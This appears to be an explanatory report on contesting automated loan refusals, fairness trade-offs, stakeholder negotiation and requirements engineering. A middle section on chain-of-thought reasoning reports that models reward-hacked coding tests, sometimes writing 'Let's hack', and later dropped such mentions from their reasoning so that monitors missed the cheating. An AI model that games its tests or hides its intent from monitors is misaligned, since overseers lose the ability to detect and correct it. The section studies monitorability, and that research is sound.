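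The disadvantage is that applicants have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider this division of labour reasonable for judging whether a model is reliable. Experts produce the evidence, and everyone else is entitled to an assurance that it exists and meets proper standards, much as people rely on scientists. But a refused applicant usually wants to challenge one decision, and an assurance about the model doesn't help her much. If an auditor certifies that 95% of the bank's refusals are correct and the bank refuses 1,000 people, the 50 who were refused by mistake receive the same assurance as the other 950.

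The experts may also fail to do their job. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families. Górski describes how the public authorities accepted the results because the "computer said so", when they should have questioned them. Applicants can't easily tell whether a supervisor is careful, particularly if her findings are confidential. They might trust an auditor chosen by a consumer organisation more than one chosen by the bank.

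Even a conscientious bank may be unable to show an auditor the evidence she needs. Jankov and Piernot (2026) observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. For example, the phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet had produced the assessment. A bank that buys scores from an agency would need a contract that lets its auditors examine the agency's model.

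### Lawful explanations of wrong decisions

The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people challenge decisions as well as understand them. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that the usual methods can help people challenge decisions. A loan refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the bank misjudged the risk based on her data, for example by giving her a 62% risk of default when only 40% of people with the same data default. They prove that counterfactuals, LIME charts and if-then rules don't establish either kind of error, even when the reader's common sense is sound.

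Suppose a bank refuses a loan of 6,000 euros and tells the applicant that it would have lent her 5,990. She objects that two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer. If she's right, the bank has misjudged one of them, but it may be that the bank should have refused the smaller loan too.

A LIME chart has a similar limitation. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would have lowered her risk score, which makes no sense, then the model's probabilities must be wrong for some applications close to hers. The decision to refuse her could still be correct, because her true risk might be 70% instead of 62%. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one for a similar application is a weak reason to overturn a decision.

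Freiesleben and colleagues think other evidence would do better. The clearest case is evidence of a mistake in the data. If the bank has recorded missed payments by someone else with the same name, and its model would approve the applicant without them, the bank has to reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model doesn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

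Their third proposal uses the fact that a bank could have chosen among many equally good models. Suppose 40 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 60 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 60 of the models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of misjudging her.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how far the models disagree. The bank would have to word this carefully, because the 40% figure means that the outcome depended heavily on its choice of model, not that her refusal had a 40% chance of being wrong. This dependence seems a good reason for a person to look at her application again, but it doesn't show whether the bank should approve it.

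They argue that European law already gives people some right to these kinds of evidence. The argument looks strongest for evidence of mistakes in the data, since the Court requires companies to reveal which personal data they used. It is less obvious that an applicant has a right to know what other models, which the bank never used, would have decided.

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about one use of counterfactuals. If the bank would have approved the same applicant had she been a man, she has grounds to challenge the refusal whether or not she would have repaid. They also require the information to show only a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, rather than prove a mistake.

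But the bank is unlikely to volunteer such a counterfactual, and advice about how to qualify next time won't reveal it, because it concerns things people can change. Changing one characteristic at a time may not reveal discrimination either. A model might still refuse a Black woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but approve her if she were a white man. To rule this out, someone has to test every combination of changes. There are three combinations with two characteristics and 31 with five.

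Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions, and Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar recommendation. A woman could enter her own details with only her sex changed, or with a false entry corrected, and see whether the answer changes. The number has to be limited because people could also use the questions to game or copy the model.

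Górski also objects to technical explanations, but because ordinary people can't use them. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can act on. He wants banks to justify a refusal as a judge justifies a ruling, by setting out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that connects them. A judge isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but one who consults an expert can't simply say that the expert decided. His argument is mainly legal, although he also cites research in which lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of methods like SHAP and LIME.

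A well-written justification could also conceal the real reason for a refusal. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that legal rights to an explanation are weak because they don't require explanations to be faithful to the model. That seems too sweeping, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the factors "actually considered or scored". A bank that invented respectable reasons would break either rule. But an applicant can't tell from the reasons alone whether they are accurate. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* also points out that someone who finds a fault in a SHAP chart hasn't necessarily found one in the model.

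Banks could at least state these limits. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving each explanation a card that states what the reader can and can't conclude from it. The card for a loan counterfactual might say that the bank would approve 4,000 euros if nothing else changed, but that this doesn't show whether the bank was right to refuse 6,000. To find out, the applicant would have to check the data the bank holds about her and persuade someone who can reverse the decision to review it.

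## Conflicting demands on the written reasoning of language models

Suppose the bank also asks loan applicants for a letter about their circumstances, and uses a language model to read the letter and recommend a decision. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. The model uses this text to work out its answer, but a loan officer might also take it for a ready-made explanation in plain words. Several parties want different things from the text.

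The loan officer wants an account she can read in a minute. The company that makes the model wants to keep rivals from copying it by training on the text, and doesn't want customers to read anything embarrassing. Safety evaluators, who look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour in models, want the text unpolished. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't directly grade the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. Bronson Schoen of the evaluation group Apollo Research, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, spends much of his working life reading this text unsummarised. He does so more to get a general sense of how models reason than to find a single incriminating line.

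### What the companies show

OpenAI had to choose between these demands when it released its o1 model in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that users would see a model-written summary instead of the reasoning itself. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. This works only if the reasoning is candid, so OpenAI decided not to train the model to follow company policy or please users in its reasoning. But then the reasoning might contain things that OpenAI didn't want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons for hiding the reasoning, and acknowledged that hiding it had disadvantages.

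The argument about monitoring is a good reason to leave the model's written reasoning unedited, but a weaker reason to hide it, since OpenAI could monitor text that users can also read. Hiding it mostly removes the strong motive a company would have to clean up text that its customers read. The commercial reason for hiding it is simpler, because rivals can't train on text they never see.

Developers who paid for o1 soon complained. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that OpenAI billed developers for reasoning they couldn't read.

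Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more open at first. *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. Anthropic's 2025 documentation gave "preventing misuse" as a reason for the summaries, a phrase that could cover copying as well as harmful requests. Today, developers who build on Anthropic's models never get the raw reasoning, and many models omit the summary too unless developers request it. They pay the same with or without the summary. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview among the models that omit the summary by default.

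| Model | What a developer who uses it can read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | A summary |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download | The full reasoning |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full reasoning |
| Claude 4 models in 2025 | A summary |
| Many Claude models in 2026 | Nothing by default, or a summary on request |

The entry for gpt-oss comes from *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI has little choice about showing this model's reasoning, because people who run a model on their own computers can read everything it produces.

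Anthropic says its customers receive the reasoning as encrypted blocks, which they send back with each new message so that the model keeps the full context. The bank's files could therefore contain the reasoning behind a refusal in a form that nobody at the bank can read. If a court asked how the model had treated the applicant's letter, the bank could produce at most a summary, unless the developer agreed to release the original.

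### What happens when training shapes the text

OpenAI tested its worry about polished reasoning in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), where a model had to finish incomplete software so that it passed automatic tests. The model sometimes cheated, for example by making the software skip the tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The model often wrote its plan in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second model that read the reasoning along with the code caught far more of the cheating than one given only the code.

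The researchers then gave the model a lower reward whenever the monitor, a second model, found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the plan to cheat no longer appeared in the reasoning. In this part of the experiment, the monitor could read only the reasoning. A monitor that also read the code would have caught some of these cases.

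Google later found the same effect in a training run not designed as an experiment. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of the model's reward hacks that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

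The 61% is a fall in vocabulary, while the other two percentages are shares of the hacks that the model carried out. None of the three shows whether the model hacked more or less often overall. To estimate that, Google looked at features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking, and these rose by 26%. Treating that figure as a rise in the number of hacks is only roughly right, but it lets us put the results on one scale.

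| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Hacking had grown by about a quarter, and the number of silent hacks had roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The reasoning still mentioned most hacks, so it had some use.

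Google compared the affected run with a similar one in which the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. But the affected run was small and was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

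In both cases, developers or their software rewarded text that looked good to one reader, and the text became less informative to another. The same could happen at the bank. Suppose applicants complain that the model's reasoning mentions their children, and the developer penalises any such mention. The reasoning would soon stop mentioning children, but the recommendations might still depend on them, and a supervisor who searched the text for discrimination would find less evidence of it than before. This could happen without anyone meaning to deceive her, unlike when a bank deliberately picks a flattering chart.

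### How much shaping does harm

Other companies have made mistakes like Google's. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic had already made a separate, smaller mistake of this kind. Redwood Research concluded that people should trust the models' reasoning significantly less. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several of its released models.

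It is unclear whether OpenAI's error did any damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the company's evidence (RL is reinforcement learning, training by reward). The grading software gave much the same scores whether or not it could see the reasoning. A standard measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one of the models without the error and got a similar result. The reviewer thought this removed about 80% of the additional concern the error had raised.

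The remaining worry is about rare statements. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the error affected 1.5% of episodes. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be 15 episodes in a million. The model might then learn to leave the goal out of its reasoning, and the standard measure wouldn't change because the rest of the text would stay the same. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

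Whether fifteen in a million is enough to change a model depends on how many episodes the training involved. OpenAI knows the number of episodes but treats it as commercially sensitive. The company's wish to keep its methods from rivals therefore makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they can still learn anything from the model's reasoning.

### How faithful the reasoning is

Evaluators call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. If the reasoning was never very faithful, evaluators would lose less from shaping it than the last few examples suggest.

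Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) slipped hints about the answers into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. In another test, models learned to earn rewards by picking wrong answers that the hints pointed to. They did this more than 99% of the time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

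The bank could run a similar check by taking 100 letters that mention a new baby, deleting the mention and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If it changes for 20 letters, and the original reasoning referred to the baby in only five of those, the reasoning is a poor guide to whether the model penalises new parents. The check is a better guide, and it works even if the bank can't read the reasoning.

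Small choices in training can affect faithfulness too. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a programming task and asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit them anyway, and their reasoning was faithful about this in one training run but not in another. The unfaithful run included a common *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward when a model's text drifts too far from what it would have written before training. One possible explanation is that the original model, having been asked not to cheat, would seldom have written about cheating, so the penalty favoured text that looked innocent. This is a guess, and the finding comes from comparing just two runs. If the finding holds up, developers can make reasoning less informative without grading its content.

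Researchers have also found signs of reasoning that models don't write down. The newsletter writer akulakov describes a case from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced phrases about what the grader was likely to check, but the written reasoning didn't mention this. The tool's translations may also be inexact, so this evidence is only suggestive.

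The text still has some value. OpenAI's monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the reasoning, and a monitor can spot "Let's hack" even in an incomplete account. Redwood Research distinguishes between what a model tends to write down and what it has to write down to do the task, and thinks that training against the reasoning mostly affects what it tends to write. On a long and difficult problem, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps, so they should appear in the text. A model could probably recommend a decision on a one-page letter with hardly any written reasoning. If so, the bank has less reason to rely on the text than a company whose model spends hours writing software.

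Anthropic's researchers read a model's written reasoning when they study its behaviour, but they treat it "cautiously". They also change a scenario and rerun it to see whether the model behaves differently.

### A raw text and a separate summary

In its 2025 report, OpenAI recommended that companies wanting to show users something leave the reasoning itself alone and have a second model summarize it or remove unsuitable passages. Only the second model then has to be polite, brief or discreet, because customers never read the first model's reasoning. This is a version of the arrangement in which the supervisor sees more of the bank's model than the applicant does.

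The separation is incomplete because developers still train the first model's answers. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't strongly distinguish the reasoning from the answer. Habits that developers reward in the answer can then spread to the reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on any faults in the older models' reasoning.

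Users lose the most. In the example of the letters, the reasoning mentioned the baby in five of the 20 cases where it mattered. If the summary keeps three of those five mentions, the loan officer learns of it in three of the 20 cases. In the other 17, she can't tell whether the mention was missing from the reasoning or left out of the summary. The developer also chooses how the summary is written, and might prefer one that omits awkward details such as the baby.

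Leaving the reasoning alone has disadvantages for the companies too. OpenAI's experiment suggests that light pressure on the reasoning can make a model somewhat more capable and better behaved, and companies that apply none forgo this. They also accumulate records that might embarrass them if a court or regulator asked to see the reasoning. And they have to keep the grading software from reading it, which Anthropic and OpenAI both failed to do. Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have exposed Anthropic's 8% error. It also suggests an automatic test that alters the reasoning in some episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

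Evaluators inside the company that develops a language model can get whatever written reasoning they want from it, while outside evaluators need the company's permission. A bank's supervisor can order the bank to hand over its documents, but may have no such power over the developer of a language model that the bank rents.

The developer could let an independent auditor confidentially compare a random sample of summaries with the raw text. The bank would then know how often the summaries leave out something that matters. To find out how often the raw text itself leaves out something that matters, the auditor would instead have to change the letters and see what the model recommends.

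## Whether people agree once a trade-off is explained to them

The bank, its applicants and its supervisor could all know exactly what they would give up under each version of the lending model and still want different versions. People who explain trade-offs often expect stakeholders who see the same options and drawbacks to come to want the same thing. Whether they do depends on why they disagreed.

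### Mistaken costs and different priorities

Of the bank's models in the first section, A is 82% accurate with a 12-point gap in approval rates, B is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap, and C is 76% accurate with a 2-point gap. Suppose four people differ in how much accuracy they would give up to narrow the gap by one point. At first, they all believe that narrowing the gap greatly reduces accuracy, and guess that B is only 74% accurate and C 66%.

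| Person | Accuracy she would give up per point of gap | Choice before she learns the real figures | Choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank manager | 0.2 points | A | A |
| Loan officer | 0.5 points | A | B |
| Supervisor | 1 point | A | B |
| Applicants' representative | 2 points | B | C |

The explanation corrects a mistake that all four had made, and three of them change their choice. But they agree less than before, because the shared mistake had hidden how different their priorities were. Three of the six possible pairs disagreed at the start, and five disagree at the end.

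Learning a different fact could lead them to agree. For example, all four would choose model E, with 82% accuracy and a 4-point gap, if the developers found it. Explanation can resolve a disagreement about what the options are or what their drawbacks are. When people agree on the facts but not on how much accuracy to give up for a narrower gap, explanation can only show them how much they disagree. The same is true of disagreements over how to share costs. If model B leads to more defaults, the bank can calculate how much it would lose by absorbing them and how much more interest borrowers would pay to cover them, but neither figure shows who ought to pay.

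### What 777 people chose

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to choose between conflicting goals. Each participant read about one automated system, assigned at random. The system estimated the risk of heart disease for an insurer, a bad hire for an employer, reoffending for prison sentencing, or default for a mortgage lender.

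Participants first rated decisions by humans and by the system. For mortgages, 72.5% found human decisions acceptable and 46.2% accepted automated ones. Participants also preferred human decisions for hiring and sentencing, but for insurance they found the two about equally acceptable, at 49% and 48%.

Each participant then made four choices between pairs of goals. Each choice had four options, none of them neutral. When fairness conflicted with accuracy in hiring, for example, the options ran from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that doesn't favour them but is highly incorrect. Security meant that nobody could tamper with the system. Privacy meant that an employee couldn't find out whether a particular person's sensitive data was used to train the system, work out how many women were in the data, or reconstruct the sensitive records. The table shows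 the percentage who leaned towards the goal named first.

| Choice | Insurance | Hiring | Prison | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 78 | 68 | 80 | 75 |
| Accuracy over security | 68 | 72 | 60 | 74 |
| Security over fairness | 55 | 49 | 60 | 67 |
| Fairness over privacy (who is in the data) | 46 | 76 | 63 | 40 |
| Fairness over privacy (number of women) | 44 | 67 | 73 | 43 |
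| Privacy (who is in the data) over security | 52 | 43 | 51 | 67 |
| Privacy (number of women) over security | 59 | 53 | 53 | 54 |
| Privacy (reconstructing records) over security | 55 | 49 or 59 | 49 or 59 | 62 |

Two entries are uncertain. The paper labels two different results in the last row as hiring, but one of them is presumably for prison. The 46% for insurance may be too high, because the breakdown of those who chose privacy adds up to 61%, not 54%.

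Bosri and colleagues conclude that preferences depend heavily on context, but the evidence is strong for only two of the eight choices, those between fairness and the first two kinds of privacy. Participants mostly chose fairness over privacy in hiring and sentencing, and privacy over fairness in insurance and mortgages. In the other six choices, the differences between scenarios were not statistically significant. Participants preferred accuracy to both fairness and security in every scenario.

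The type of sensitive data also changed with the scenario: a criminal record in hiring, wealth in sentencing, mental health in insurance and membership of a minority in mortgages. Some participants thought employers ought to know about criminal records anyway, so they may have been reacting to the data more than to the setting. The question about the number of women used the same data in every scenario and produced the same pattern, which suggests that the setting matters too. But the same people answered both questions, so one answer may have influenced the other.

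The written comments show that participants often meant something different by fairness than the researchers did. One thought that keeping customers' demographics private gave them "a fair chance at obtaining the loan". Others saw tampering as deliberate discrimination, and therefore worse than a bias the system had learned from its data. Many considered any inaccurate result unfair. A participant listed in the table as choosing privacy over fairness may therefore have thought her choice was the fair one.

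Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the options. One worried that if the hiring system didn't reveal criminal records, it would hire people who had them. But the option concerned the people whose data had trained the system, not job applicants. A clearer explanation might well have changed this participant's answer.

The wording probably made bias look harmless. Bosri and colleagues used hair colour to avoid existing stereotypes, and wrote of "favouring" a group to keep participants from giving the answer that sounds best. Some participants then said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another, although when jobs are limited, favouring one group marginalises the other. The trade-off was also extreme. Participants could remove the bias completely only by accepting highly incorrect results, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was negligible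 in four public programmes. Someone who rejects the trade-off in the study might readily accept such a small loss.

Above all, participants made each choice once, with the costs already stated. The study can't show whether explaining those costs changed what anybody wanted.

### Putting the frontier on a screen

Several tools aim to help an organisation choose a model by showing it the Pareto frontier. *FAIRPLAI* describes one that trains many models with different levels of privacy and fairness and measures each one's accuracy. The bank's results might look like this (the figures are invented). A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

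| Model | Privacy (ε) | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 | 3 points | 71% |
| Q | 0.8 | 4 points | 77% |
| R | 0.8 | 9 points | 80% |
| S | 2.5 | 3 points | 80% |
| T | 8 | 5 points | 82% |

A manager can ask for "strong" privacy, "moderate" fairness and at least 75% accuracy instead of starting from the numbers. The tool translates strong privacy into an ε between 0.5 and 1, and moderate fairness into a gap of at most five points. It then offers the most accurate model that meets every requirement, which is Q. She can loosen one requirement at a time to see what she would gain. If she accepts "lenient" fairness, she can have R, which is three points more accurate than Q but has more than twice the gap. If she accepts "moderate" privacy instead, she can have S, which is as accurate as R and has a smaller gap than Q. S would give past customers less privacy, while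 R would widen the gap for applicants from the group with fewer approvals.

The tool saves her requirements, the models that met them, her choice and her reasons in what the paper calls a selection contract. An auditor could later see which options she had turned down.

The words on the screen can influence the choice, though. The tool describes an ε of 1 as meaning that an observer can't confidently tell whether it used a given person's data. By the definition of differential privacy, an observer who starts out 50% sure that it did could become up to 73% sure. Some past customers might not call that strong protection, but they would have no reason to question the wording unless they saw the number.

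The figures also have to be right. *FAIRPLAI* reports two results that are hard to reconcile: accuracy on a census dataset fell from 80% to 51% when the models had to be both private and fair, yet the model the tool selected for the same data was 82% accurate at an ε of 1.

The only test with people checked whether they understood the translation. Participants saw a model's technical settings and correctly picked the matching plain-language description 91% of the time. They didn't choose a model, so the test doesn't show whether seeing a frontier changes decisions or reduces disagreement.

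### Explaining first, then negotiating

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) explained the options to people individually before bringing them together. They spent an hour with each of 18 people without AI training, explaining eight measures of fairness for a credit-rating model. Participants could click through from each measure to the individual applicants behind it, and then ranked their three favourite measures.

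They didn't converge. Seven ranked *conditional statistical parity* first, which compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same kind of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose *consistency*, which requires that similar applicants get the same answer. Two of them ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first. The gap they would tolerate between groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points.

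The researchers then put people with different preferences together in three teams and asked each team to reach a unanimous decision. They left the teams to negotiate as they liked, without the formal methods that requirements engineers use.

The first team voted until two measures were left, and then split three to three. In the second team, everyone explained their choices in turn, and nobody changed their mind. The third held a debate in which a few members did most of the talking. All three teams eventually combined several measures. The first team, for example, would apply conditional statistical parity to everyone and use counterfactual fairness to review complaints.

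Participants did learn from the discussion. One realised only then that using consistency means deciding which applicants count as similar, and argued against it for that reason. But the combined measures postponed part of the conflict. If one model does better on conditional statistical parity and another on counterfactual fairness, the bank still has to pick one. The teams never had to make that choice or give up any accuracy. Luo and colleagues also didn't record what participants preferred before the explanation, so the explanation may have brought them closer together or pushed them further apart.

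### Designing a rule together

Another approach is to combine people's views by voting, even if they still disagree. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year doing this with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens offer it surplus food, its staff decide which organisation gets each donation, and volunteers deliver it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neediest people may miss out. When the project began, 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

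Twenty-three people took part: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and software learned a model of their priorities from the answers. Fifteen also wrote an explicit scoring rule and compared it with the learned model, and ten of those fifteen kept the learned model because it represented them better.

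The 23 models then vote on every donation. Under the Borda rule, each model ranks all the eligible organisations, and higher-ranked organisations get more points. Participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. In this invented example, first place is worth two points per vote and second place one, and all members of a group vote the same way.

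| | Staff (46 votes) | Recipients (24) | Volunteers (19) | Donors (11) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby food pantry | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 114 |
| Shelter | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 119 |
| Pantry in a poor district | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 67 |

The shelter wins because no group put it last, even though only the volunteers put it first. Similarly, with the real models, the top twelve recommendations often didn't include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see what those first choices had been.

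Lee and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with 1,760 past donations. The median organisation received four donations instead of two, and food went to areas with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, up from 18.3%. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The staff could therefore have served poorer areas with shorter trips, but they missed these options partly because they tended to think of organisations they had recently used. Much of the conflict between need and distance was avoidable, although a simulation can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

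Participants also saw the other groups' models. Employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and found that some cared just as much about need. This corrected a factual mistake but didn't make the groups' priorities the same, since employees still gave travel time much more weight than the other groups did. Eight participants were reassured to find that everyone shared the same basic principles. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still thought the rule was fair, because everyone had helped to make it.

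This was an easy case in some ways. The participants had volunteered, they all wanted to feed people, and they were content to give the organisation the largest say. A bank's applicants would probably be less willing to give the bank that much say. The people who eat the food had no vote, because the organisation had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the organisation worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same voting method for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but doesn't put it into practice.

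### Explaining how a conflict was settled

Explanations of AI systems usually cover how a system reached an output, not why it balances competing interests as it does. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) proposes that recommender systems, the software that suggests songs or products, also explain that balance through a "meta-explanation on how tensions were resolved". For instance, a music service might explain how it weighs listeners' tastes against giving artists exposure. The paper leaves open how to produce such explanations.

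One of their own examples shows what an explanation of the settlement might contain. In a simulated shop, the system considers only items that a customer would probably rate above a certain level, and recommends the most profitable of them. A level of 4.5 brings in the most money, because customers ignore many of the suggestions when the level is lower, and the system has too few profitable items to choose from when it is higher. In an ordinary explanation, the shop would tell a customer that she had liked similar things. To explain the settlement, it would add that it picked the most profitable item she was likely to enjoy and had set the level to maximise its profit, which she could object to even if she liked the item.

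Simple versions already exist. The screen that Lee and colleagues built for the food charity's staff shows how each group ranked an organisation and how many points it received. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for dividing a budget among community projects. Participants first decide together how to weigh individual votes against the group's shared values. Afterwards, each participant gets a "voting receipt" showing how their part of the budget was spent.

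The bank could give a refused applicant the figures for models A, B and C and say that it chose B because narrowing the gap further would have reduced accuracy too much. It could add that its risk committee decided this without consulting applicants. This wouldn't help anyone game the model, since it doesn't mention the model's inputs. It also wouldn't tell the applicant whether her own refusal was correct, but she would know whom to argue with and about what. The bank might prefer not to mention that it didn't consult applicants. As with explained court rulings, a well-written account could also make people less inclined to object without making the trade-off itself any better.

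### The same choice before and after

None of these studies had the same groups make the same choice before and after an explanation, which would show whether explanation produces agreement. The food-donation project came close, because participants saw the other groups' models, but Lee and colleagues didn't collect a second set of models afterwards. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) used a related sequence with groups dividing goods. The groups saw what made the algorithm's division fair and how it had turned out, and could then adjust it together.

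For lending, the researchers would need applicants, loan officers, developers and supervisors. Each would choose among models A, B and C, guess how accurate each model is, and say how much accuracy they would give up for a narrower gap. A random half would then get an explanation of the real figures, and everyone would choose again. The other half are needed for comparison, because some people change their answers just from being asked twice. The researchers should also tell participants that a real lender will take the result into account, because it is easy to give up a bank's money when the bank is imaginary.

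The main result would be the share of pairs of people from different groups who disagree before and after the explanation. The guesses about accuracy would show why that share changed. If the guesses became correct and the choices converged, the groups had mostly disagreed about facts. If the choices stayed apart even though the guesses became correct, or moved further apart as they did for the four people at the start of this section, explaining the same figures further would be unlikely to help. The groups would then need a way to decide without agreeing, such as a vote, and would first have to settle how much each group's vote should count.

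## How requirements engineering finds, records and settles conflicts

Software engineers often have to build one system for people who want different things. *Requirements engineering* is the discipline of establishing what a system must do, how well and for whom. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (Burkin, 2023) describes five activities, which engineers repeat as they learn more. They gather stakeholders' needs, look for conflicts and negotiate, write down what the stakeholders agree, check the document with them, and manage later changes.

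Engineers usually justify this work by the cost of late corrections. Burkin cites a well-known estimate that a problem often costs about 100 times as much to fix after delivery as in the early stages, but also a later analysis of 171 projects that mostly found no significant increase in the time late fixes took. A bank has another reason to look for conflicts early, because giving applicants a different kind of explanation is expensive once it has trained its loan officers and designed its refusal letters.

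### What the software can guarantee

Burkin borrows an example from the computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde. A train's doors must stay closed while the train is moving. The software can't observe the train directly. It receives a reading from a speed sensor and sends a signal to the doors, so engineers can only require it to signal "closed" whenever the reading isn't zero. The doors stay closed in practice only if the sensor is right and the doors obey. In symbols,

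SofReq, Asm, Dom ⊨ SysReq.

The requirement on the software (SofReq), the assumptions about people and devices (Asm) and the facts about the world (Dom) together guarantee the requirement on the whole system (SysReq). If an assumption is false, the system can fail even when the software meets its requirement.

A bank might require that nobody loses a loan because of somebody else's missed payments. Its software can list the missed payments in the refusal letter, but meeting the requirement also depends on several assumptions: the applicant reads the letter, she notices that the payments aren't hers, and somebody at the bank has the time and authority to correct the record. If the complaints desk is three months behind, she knows why she was refused but still has no loan. An engineer who writes these assumptions down will see that the bank needs more staff as well as better letters.

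### Requirements that a system meets well enough

A *functional requirement* describes what a system does, for example that the bank's software sends reasons with every refusal. A *quality requirement*, or non-functional requirement, describes how well the system does it, for example that applicants can understand those reasons. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) classified explainability as a quality requirement. They used a hypothetical hiring system to investigate how engineers could elicit, specify and verify it, and hoped that this would eventually lead to a standard way of certifying explainable systems. According to *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026), they also argued that developers should treat such requirements as explicit trade-offs.

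Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) disagree with this classification and treat explainability as a functional requirement in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*. In practice, the two positions are probably closer than they sound. Developers can't program "applicants understand their refusals" directly, so they have to break it down into functions, such as generating a letter with certain contents. The quality requirement still matters, because a letter can have all the right contents and be incomprehensible.

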